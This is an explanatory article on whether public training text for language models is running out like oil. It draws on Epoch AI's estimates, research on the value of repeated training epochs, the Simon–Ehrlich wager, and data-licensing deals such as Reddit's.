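# Is AI training data depleted like oil? Reuse, markets and unused stocks

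## What the oil analogy claims about training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people wrote and put on the public internet. Some AI researchers and executives compare this text to oil. They say that it built up over a long time, that the industry is using it up quickly, and that it cannot be replaced with a second supply. The best-known version comes from a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence.

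Sutskever was discussing pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. He told the audience that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". In the transcript on CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" and concludes that the field has hit "peak data", meaning the supply of new human text for training has reached its limit. He therefore expects pre-training as developers know it to end.

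This claim is narrower than the slogan because it concerns only one method of training. Sutskever also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to a report from The Verge that Low (2024) reposted. He expected the shortage of new text to push developers towards other methods. McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, describes the systems Sutskever had in mind, which would reason more and act more on their own. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the most widely used forecast of when text will run short, similarly compared the rush for human writing to a "literal gold rush" in a story that Fortune (2024) carried.

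### Hubbert's model of oil production

"Peak data" is a play on "peak oil", a concept that the geoscientist M. King Hubbert introduced in 1956, as Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, recounts. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began with geology. Fossil fuels took about 500 million years to form, so on any human timescale industry is working through "an initially fixed supply". Yearly output must start at zero, rise, and eventually return to zero. If $P(t)$ is the output in year $t$ and $Q$ is all the oil that will ever come out of the ground, then

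$$Q = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The area under the production curve cannot exceed the recoverable amount of oil, so rapid early growth forces an early peak. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves without a fixed formula. He later adopted a symmetrical bell curve, which peaks when half of the recoverable oil has been extracted.

This argument depends mostly on exponential growth. American crude output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930. By the end of 1955 the country had produced about 53 billion barrels, the first half in 80 years and the second half in 16. Hubbert put the ultimate American total at 150 billion barrels, which gave a peak around 1965. Raising the total by a third, to 200 billion, delayed the peak only to about 1970. American output did peak in 1970, although shale oil later reversed the decline.

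Hubbert's forecast was also conditional. He said that US output would peak given the technology, rate of discovery and estimated total amount of oil of his day. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that he never said the United States was "running out of oil".

### What a depletion argument has to assume

For a resource to run down in the way Hubbert described, four things have to be true, or nearly true:

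- Use destroys the resource. Burning a barrel of oil leaves one barrel less for everyone else. Economists call a good non-rival if one user can use it without leaving less for others, and oil is plainly not such a good.
- The stock is fixed, or grows too slowly to matter.
- Higher prices cannot enlarge the supply by much.
- Somebody knows roughly how large the stock is.

The last two assumptions depend on what one counts. A resource is everything that exists, while a reserve is the part that people can recover under current prices, methods and law. Hubbert counted the oil that 1956 techniques could extract, about a third of what lay underground, and he expected better techniques to slow the decline more than delay the peak. His paper also gives reasons for caution about such counts. An earlier estimate for the Middle East, 155 billion barrels, had proved so low that he used 375 billion. In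 Illinois, output peaked, fell for decades and then rose to a second, higher peak after drillers began to explore with the seismograph.

The distinction between resources and reserves also applies to text. A newspaper's archive is part of the resource whether or not anyone may train on it, but it is part of the reserve only if the publisher agrees or the law lets developers use it anyway. The archive is excludable, which means its owner can keep others from using it. It can also be non-rival, because training a model on its articles does not use them up. Text could therefore be scarce because developers lack access to it, even if training depletes none of it.

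### How much public text there is

Researchers measure text in tokens, the units a language model reads, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Unique tokens are the distinct text available for training, counted once however often the model reads it. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Researchers judge a trained model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting text it did not train on; lower is better. Effective data is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as a given amount of repeated text.

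The best-known estimate of the stock comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a middle estimate of 2028.

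*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper, keeps the date of its first version but contains the newer figures and explains how the group reached them. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each of these inputs is uncertain, so the group ran a simulation over the plausible values, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.

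Much of the web is junk, so the group assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the remaining amount, because training on good text more than once can improve a model. Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15 at most, and the group lowered the upper figure to 5 as more realistic. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling it gives 306 trillion.

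So the 300 trillion figure already accounts for filtering and repetition. In that example, it represents only about 100 trillion unique tokens. Increasing the 300 trillion to allow for repeated reading would count the repetition twice.

The estimate has changed a great deal. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it before 2026. They revised this because of two findings: carefully filtered web pages could beat books and papers as training material, and training for several epochs did little harm. These findings made more of the existing text usable, much as a better drilling method turns oil resources into reserves. The figures appear not to have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's page showed no revision in May 2026, and an explainer by Silicon Canals still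 used the same numbers that September.

The largest training set in the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), is that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, with about 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3, released a month later, used 36 trillion. The training sets disclosed in 2026 are no larger: Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* used 27 trillion, and NVIDIA reports about 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

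Even the largest of these totals is about 13% of the central estimate, and some include text generated by other models. Villalobos and colleagues had found that datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion by 2026, but disclosed sizes have levelled off. Developers may have already used the good text that is easy to get, or they may now prefer to use their computing power for other kinds of training. The disclosures are consistent with either explanation, and they omit important models. OpenAI and Google, for instance, did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

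### Demand is outgrowing supply

The forecast compares two growth rates, so it can hold even if no text disappears. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pre-training quadruples. Other estimates of text growth differ, but the gap is so wide that the differences hardly matter. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, spoke of 7% a year in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, and Villalobos and colleagues allowed for 0% to 10%.

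The web's growth also overstates the growth in human writing. By August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether such text is a good substitute for human writing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new, useful training text, but leaves open how much of the gap AI-generated text can fill.

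Hubbert's forecast added up every barrel ever burned, whereas Villalobos and colleagues compare the stock of text with the amount a single training run needs. They call the stock "fully utilized" when one run needs all of it. Another developer can train on the same stock the following year. An oil field past its peak yields less and less, but a training set that has reached the limit of public text stays the same size.

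That could still hurt, since developers have relied on larger datasets to make better models. But the forecasters do not expect a sudden halt. They calculate that enlarging models while holding the data constant could bring as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in computing power normally would, before progress flattened out. They also expect some combination of machine-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to get around the limit. Their estimate covers only public human text. A wider Epoch AI estimate, cited in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), includes images, audio and video and ranges from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

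### How many years does more data buy?

If demand grows exponentially, a larger supply postpones the limit by less than one might think. A rough yardstick makes this concrete. Training a model takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so $N = D/20$. Putting the two together gives

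$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

The amount of training data needed grows with the square root of computation, so if computation quadruples every year, the data needed doubles. Multiplying the supply by $m$ then makes it last about $\log_2 m$ years longer. Twice as much text lasts one more year, and ten times as much lasts a little over three more.

The formula gives sensible results for both current and projected training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, which corresponds to 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed training sets. The run that Villalobos and colleagues expect to exhaust the stock would take $5\times10^{28}$ operations, which corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens.

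The fourfold growth figure is now a little low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, data needs would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The table also shows a slower case, in which training computation grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips currently does.

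| Supply multiplied by | Years bought if computation grows 4× a year | 5× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 10.1 |

These illustrative numbers ignore the slow growth in the amount of text and assume that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter. Many use far more so that they can train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues found that doing this moderately would bring the limit forward by about a year.

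Still, the yardstick is consistent with the group's more careful modelling. They calculated that private messages and closed platforms could roughly triple the raw stock of text, delaying the limit by about a year and a half. The yardstick gives $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 years. It also explains why a poor estimate of the stock affects the forecast less than one might expect. The whole interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, a tenfold range, changes the date by only about three years. Defenders of the oil analogy can fairly say that Hubbert's extra 50 billion barrels also made little difference to his forecast.

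The forecast is much more sensitive to changes in demand. Part of the recent growth in computation came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster. A rising share of computation also goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, often in simulated environments that need no new web text. If either trend limits demand for text, each doubling of the supply will last longer than the table's first two columns suggest.

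## Training on the same text more than once

Economists object to the oil analogy's first assumption, that use destroys the resource. Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, grants that both oil and data became valuable only after a long series of inventions for refining them. But people can copy, share and reuse data "without diminishing their original value", and they keep producing more of it, whereas the quantity of oil is fixed. Some data does lose value with age, but training does not cause that loss. Farronato's example is a person's recent searches and purchases, which soon stop being relevant as habits change.

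One developer's training leaves the text intact for others, but a single model gains less from it with each repetition. The model learns from a passage by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the passage better, and each adjustment leaves less to learn. A new model starts training afresh, so the same text is new to it.

### How much rereading is worth

Until 2023 most developers trained large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. The main comparison held model size and total training tokens fixed and varied how much of the text was unique. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once. Another of the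 same size was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher. Performance on a set of 19 language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four epochs.

They then fitted a formula to the results. It assumes that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up this shrinking series gives, to a close approximation,

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

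Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and $D'$ is the effective data. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetitions lose value. The best fit was about 15, which means that each repetition is worth roughly 6% less than the previous one. Four epochs are one first reading and three repetitions, so

$$D' = U + 15U\left(1 - e^{-3/15}\right) \approx 3.7U$$

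Training on a text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. As the number of repetitions grows, the exponential term approaches zero and $D'$ approaches its upper limit of $16U$.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Years bought if computation grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
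| No limit | 16 | 4.0 |

The last column uses the earlier measure. The years in it do not delay the date Epoch AI forecasts, because that forecast already allows for repetition. Raising the allowance from threefold to the 10.5-fold gain of sixteen epochs would add only about 1.8 years to the forecast.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using code to make up for a shortage of text, and found that Python could replace up to half of a model's English training text without making the model worse at language tasks. They estimate that a developer who doubles a dataset by adding code and then trains on it for four epochs gets eight times as many training tokens with little loss of quality.

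### When rereading makes a model worse

Under the 2023 formula, extra epochs either lower a model's loss or leave it unchanged. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, a problem known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in, for example, models trained for 44 epochs. They excluded such runs from the fit where they could identify them, because the formula cannot represent a rising loss.

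Kim and colleagues asked what a developer with unlimited computing power but a fixed amount of text should do. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, loss fell at first and then rose as they added epochs. Using larger models did not solve this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two changes helped a great deal. The first was stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising. The researchers mainly used weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The second was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, the researchers estimated that the two changes together could match a standard recipe trained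 on 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text. They had already tuned the number of epochs in the standard recipe, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

These gains take a lot of compute, though. The five models together have 7 billion parameters, about 700 times as many as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest for 200 million tokens. The experiments are also very small. Kim and colleagues went up to 1.6 billion tokens and project from their trend lines that the advantage will persist, but the stock of usable public text is tens of thousands of times larger than their largest dataset.

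Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built overfitting into the formula for loss. The simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are standard. $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, the second term shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens $D$ grows, counting repetitions. The last term, which is new, adds a penalty that rises with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per unique token. The constant $P$ sets the size of the penalty. A large model trained on little text has the most capacity to memorise it, so its penalty is the largest.

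In their fuller version, each further repetition does more damage than the last. They therefore advise that, beyond a certain point, a fixed amount of computation is better used to train a larger model for fewer epochs. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens. The 2023 formula gave a model of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model had lower prediction error, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. Strong weight decay also cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, which fits what Kim and colleagues found.

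Regularization also explains most of a larger effect reported for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated $R^*$ at about 500 for these models, compared with 15 for ordinary models. This would mean that diffusion models can keep learning from the same text over many more passes. The datasets held only 25 to 100 million unique tokens, and the researchers trained both kinds of model with the usual weak weight decay.

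Xu, Wu and colleagues reran the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). For models of 257 million parameters, diffusion again did better under weak weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. Under strong weight decay the two were roughly comparable, at 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. Ordinary training still benefited a little from added copies of the text with some words hidden, about as much as from having 1.3 times as much unique text.

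### Why the newest estimates disagree

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of each size for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text, which gave them a curve of loss against data. For each model that reread its text, they then looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch turned out to be worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

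$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repetitions. That gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300.

Under the 2023 formula, the average repeated token keeps at least half its value for about 25 epochs. The two results are similar for the second epoch, but the newer one implies a much lower value for the tenth. It may somewhat underestimate the value of repetition in real training runs, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

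They also found that when every model read the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number for general web text stayed close to 4. A bigger model therefore needs fewer epochs only if its developer cannot find more text for it.

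Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion, that repetition is worth less when a model has more tokens per parameter. They let $R^*$ vary, and it also fell with model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an $R^*$ of roughly 19 for a model of 14 million parameters and 4 for one of 600 million. Extrapolating further, they concluded that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer epochs.

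The disagreement comes partly from definitions, since Qin and colleagues count only fresh tokens per parameter. But this cannot fully explain it, because among Chai and Xiong's models trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the smaller ones had more fresh tokens per parameter and also benefited more from four epochs.

The methods matter more. Qin and colleagues estimated the value of a repetition by fitting a smooth formula to their one-epoch runs and working backwards from it, rather than reading it off a measured curve. When a model already has plenty of text, its curve is nearly flat, so a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the amount of text. When Chai and Xiong tried this approach on their own runs, the trend they had measured disappeared. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the one-epoch fit carries over into their measure. Chai and Xiong's trend is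 therefore more credible, at least for small models. Neither team trained a model close to the size of the leading ones. Qin and colleagues stopped at 600 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong at 2 billion.

The same caution applies to paraphrasing, in which one model rewrites documents for training another. Qin and colleagues used a model of 1.7 billion parameters to turn each document into up to 16 variants, such as tables or lists of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. They extrapolate that it helps little with models of 7 billion parameters or more. A better rewriting model might change that result, and some developers of much larger models have paraphrased anyway.

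### Repetition in large models

One such developer is the coding company Poolside. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 225.8 billion parameters and a smaller successor with 33.4 billion. For the successor, the company repeated its smaller high-quality datasets much less and used rephrased text instead. This shows what its engineers preferred, but it is weak evidence that rephrasing works better, because they also changed the model's design and the web filters.

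The most detailed public accounts come from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters whose developers first removed repetition and then put some of it back. After basic filtering they had 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67% were exact copies of others. Removing those and the near-copies left 9.7 billion. They then chose which sources to repeat:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average number of readings |
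|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX source | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| General web pages | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.6 |

The developers trained on their best material several times while leaving trillions of tokens of ordinary web text unused. They judged that a third or fourth pass over a good page was more useful than a first pass over a mediocre one.

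Other developers have made the same choice. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports training a 20-billion-parameter model for four epochs on about 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text, because the team's earlier work had favoured this over a single pass through a larger but lower-quality collection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a similar policy of several epochs for the best and the rephrased web text and none for the large medium-quality pools. These counts are consistent with the small-scale experiments but do not confirm them, because none of these developers trained a second model of the same size on all-fresh text for comparison.

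The right number of epochs also depends on the material and on how a developer arranges it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions differs substantially between subject areas. In Chai and Xiong's tests, training many times on the same code, which is more predictable than prose, did more harm than training many times on the same books. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row also gave a much higher loss than repeatedly going through the whole dataset.

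Repeating examples can even work better than adding new ones in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training on selected examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with worked examples of long reasoning. For the same number of training steps, more epochs on a small set consistently gave better results than fewer epochs on a large one. But fine-tuning uses so little text that this hardly affects the overall demand for data.

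### How one use can spoil text for another

Training leaves a text intact, but people can still make it less useful to others. For example, a test question measures a model's ability only if the model has not already seen the answer. Once someone posts both online, they can end up in any later training set, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. To guard against this, Chai and Xiong removed training passages that exactly matched passages in their tests. Repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its score also makes a test less informative, so the Olmo 3 developers held back four benchmarks until the models were finished.

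Machine-written text is already common on the web and could affect far more of the supply. Farronato points out that the output of today's models becomes part of the training data for later ones, which raises questions about that data's quality and diversity. Researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get progressively worse.

Training on generated text does not always lead to collapse. Kim and colleagues had a model of 300 million parameters generate text, mixed that text with the original human writing, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did better than the one that had generated the text. But the researchers knew which text was human and could keep all of it in the mixture. A developer who collects pages from the open web often cannot tell human text from generated text, and has to pay for better filters or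 accept worse data because of what other people have published. This problem is closer to pollution than to depletion. Generated text on the web, along with contributors withdrawing their work, threatens the supply of new human text, but the copies that developers collected earlier remain as useful as before.

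## Whether higher prices bring out more data

The depletion argument also assumes that higher prices cannot enlarge the supply by much. The economist Julian Simon argued the opposite about raw materials, because a shortage raises the price and the higher price gives people a reason to relieve the shortage. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) lists the responses that optimists like Simon expect: people find new deposits, extract more from old ones, use the material more sparingly and develop substitutes. If these responses are strong enough, the material ends up no more expensive than before, even though people have used some of it up.

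AI developers have already responded in some of these ways. They built better filters, which made more of the web usable, and trained for several epochs, which gets more out of the same text. Most training text was free at the time, so they were responding to an expected shortage rather than to high prices.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Simon's best-known opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* argued that population growth was outrunning the supply of food and other resources. Simon offered to bet that the cost of raw materials, excluding those with government-controlled prices, would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

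Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. The same quantities would be priced again ten years later and adjusted for inflation. If the basket then cost more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, tin and tungsten by more than half. The basket had lost about 58% of its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

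Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon was lucky after rerunning the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, using US Geological Survey prices for the same metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8% across all 99. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

The price record looks more like wide swings around a slow trend than steadily growing scarcity. The 99 periods overlap so much that they cover only about eleven separate decades. Ehrlich's average gain over 25-year periods was 15.0%, hardly more than over ten years, whereas a steady rise of 12.8% a decade would have compounded to about 35%. The winner also depends heavily on the dates. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues quote, found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large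 margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century.

Ehrlich's basket also included no fuel, although Simon's offer had included oil. People can recycle much of the metal they use, but not the oil they burn. In October 2000 the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet the forestry professor David South that the price of oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25, after inflation, by 2010. Oil cost $81 in January 2010, and Madjd-Sadjadi paid South.

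### Ferguson and Levin on shale oil and data

In *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (2024), the historian Niall Ferguson and John-Clark Levin apply Simon's argument to data. They accept that the industry is about to run out of cheap data but deny that this will stop AI. Before the 1973 oil embargo, they write, low prices made only the most accessible oil worth extracting. Later price rises gave companies a reason to drill deeper and to break open shale rock.

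Data also varies in how much it costs to extract and refine. Some datasets are tidy, labelled and free to download. Badly scanned handwriting and unlabelled video take more work, and private records require the owner's agreement. Some useful information has not been recorded yet, and Ferguson and Levin give the hand movements of surgeons as one example. They expect AI that can do professional work to earn enough to pay for these costlier sources.

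The history of shale oil supports the idea that higher prices bring out more supply, but it also shows that the response can take decades. Oil prices soared in the 1970s, but American shale oil took off only around 2010, after drillers had learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing. National output then passed its 1970 peak. High prices made the effort worthwhile, but the industry also needed a new technique. AI developers may have much less time if they reach the limit of public text around 2028, as Villalobos and colleagues expect.

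Ferguson and Levin also describe the untapped data as "proven reserves" far larger than what developers have used so far. This overstates their case. Most of the data on their list is a resource, and a higher price will not always turn it into a reserve. A hospital that is legally barred from sharing patient records still cannot share them if a developer offers more money. Ferguson and Levin acknowledge part of this problem when they say that European privacy law puts the continent's AI companies at a disadvantage.

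In one respect, though, the supply of data should respond more to higher prices than the supply of oil does. The owner of an archive can license it to several developers, so no single buyer has to cover the whole cost of scanning and cleaning it.

### How developers pay for data

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected publicly known deals from 2020 to 2025 and sorted the ways of obtaining data into five groups.

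| Method | What the buyer pays for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | Each book, song or minute of video | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, shared equally with the author; video at $1 to $4 a minute |
| Aggregate licensing | Access to a whole collection for a set time | News Corp and OpenAI, more than $250 million over five years; Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, $16 million a year |
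| Service-based pricing | Labelling, cleaning or checking data | Scale AI's annotation platforms |
| Commissioning | New data made to order | Mercor's network of experts |
| Open commons | Nothing, because public money or volunteers support the data | Common Crawl's web archive; the Protein Data Bank |

Companies can also get data through a less visible exchange, giving people a free or subsidised service in return for the right to train on what they type into it.

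Book prices give a rough idea of how much training data money could add. A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, so at $5,000 a title each token costs nearly 4 cents. A trillion tokens, a fortieth of the largest disclosed training set, would take 7.5 million such books and cost about $38 billion. A publisher licensing books by the million would presumably charge less, but even at a hundredth of the price the bill would be $380 million. At such prices, developers can afford text that is unusually good or fills a particular gap, but they would struggle to double their training data, and doubling it would delay a shortage by only about a year.

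### Reddit's licensing deals

Users of the discussion site Reddit write its content for free, and AI developers pay Reddit for it. In 2024 Google agreed to pay about $60 million a year. Reddit also has an agreement with OpenAI, and the two deals together are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times.

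Reddit does not report its licensing income separately, but includes it in "other revenue" (PPC Land, *Reddit hits 116m users as Google search traffic remains flat*). That category brought in $43 million of Reddit's $805 million total revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it brought in $48 million of $895 million (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), up from $36 million a year earlier (Reddit, 2025). Licensing income may therefore be growing quickly, but it cannot be much more than 5% of the company's revenue.

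Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, the day after it published second-quarter results without announcing the new licensing deal investors had hoped for. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" with buyers beyond Google and OpenAI. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said Reddit wanted to be thoughtful about how to get the most value from its data. In new deals, Reddit wants visitors as well as fees, for example through chatbot answers that name Reddit as the source and direct people to the site.

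Earlier that month, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Google agreement was close to expiring and that Reddit was considering whether to renew it. According to a summary of that report in *AI侵蚀媒体流量！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Reddit had also discussed cutting off Google's access for AI purposes. The problem for Reddit is that AI search can answer a question from its posts without sending the reader to the site. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huffman as saying, "People don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit."

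The quarterly figures Rijo gives help explain Reddit's reluctance. Reddit's advertising revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 adds up to about $2.9 billion, and Google's $60 million is about 2% of that. If renewing the licence would cost Reddit more than $60 million in lost advertising, the deal is a bad one at the current price. The loss is hard to estimate. People who log in or use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so losing a visitor from a search engine matters less than losing an average one. Google might also find other ways to answer the same questions without Reddit's data.

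In late October Reddit announced that it will test a login-only mode, partly to improve advertising and partly to keep AI companies from scraping its content (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). The homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Reddit also warned that its number of daily users could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if search traffic kept falling. Its shares fell 29.2% after the announcement, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit’s Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell*.

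Google's fee fits Simon's mechanism poorly because it bought permission to use posts that people had already written, many of which crawlers could once collect for free. Demand for those posts has given Reddit a reason to close off free access, but it hasn't created more of them. Paying for permission can still enlarge the reserve when it opens something that was never freely available, such as a publisher's unreleased archive. But the money seldom goes to the people who would have to write new material. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. Reddit's users get nothing from its licences, while journalists at Le Monde receive a quarter of the newspaper's licensing revenue because their union had the power to demand it.

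### Paying experts to produce new data

Commissioning is closer to what Simon had in mind, because the payment creates new data. Mercor finds specialists for AI developers that need training material. The developers pay for the experts' time by the hour, plus a charge for organising and checking the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's revenue at $450 million a year, though that figure may already be out of date. It is more than twice Reddit's other revenue at its third-quarter rate, but much of Mercor's income presumably goes to the experts.

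Commissioned writing can produce only a small amount of text. If all $450 million paid for writing, at $100 an hour and 1,000 words an hour, it would yield 4.5 billion words, or about 6 billion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 6,000 times as many. These rates are only illustrative, but commissioned writing could not replace the web at any plausible rates.

Developers buy expert-written data because it can contain reasoning that nobody has published, such as the reasoning behind a diagnosis or a legal argument, and because a small number of good examples can matter a great deal in the later stages of training. High prices bring out more of this kind of data, but they do much less to increase the supply of bulk text for pre-training, which Sutskever said was running out.

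### What a wager on data would need

Simon and Ehrlich could settle their bet from published prices because one pound of refined copper is much like another. Training data has no comparable price, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give several reasons. Buyers must examine a dataset to judge it, but they can then copy it, so sellers are reluctant to show it. Even a close inspection may not reveal whether the seller has the right to license the data. A dataset's value also depends on the buyer's plans for it and the data the buyer already owns. Most deals are therefore negotiated privately and individually, and some are hard to put a single price on. News Corp, for example, receives part of its payment as credit for using OpenAI's models.

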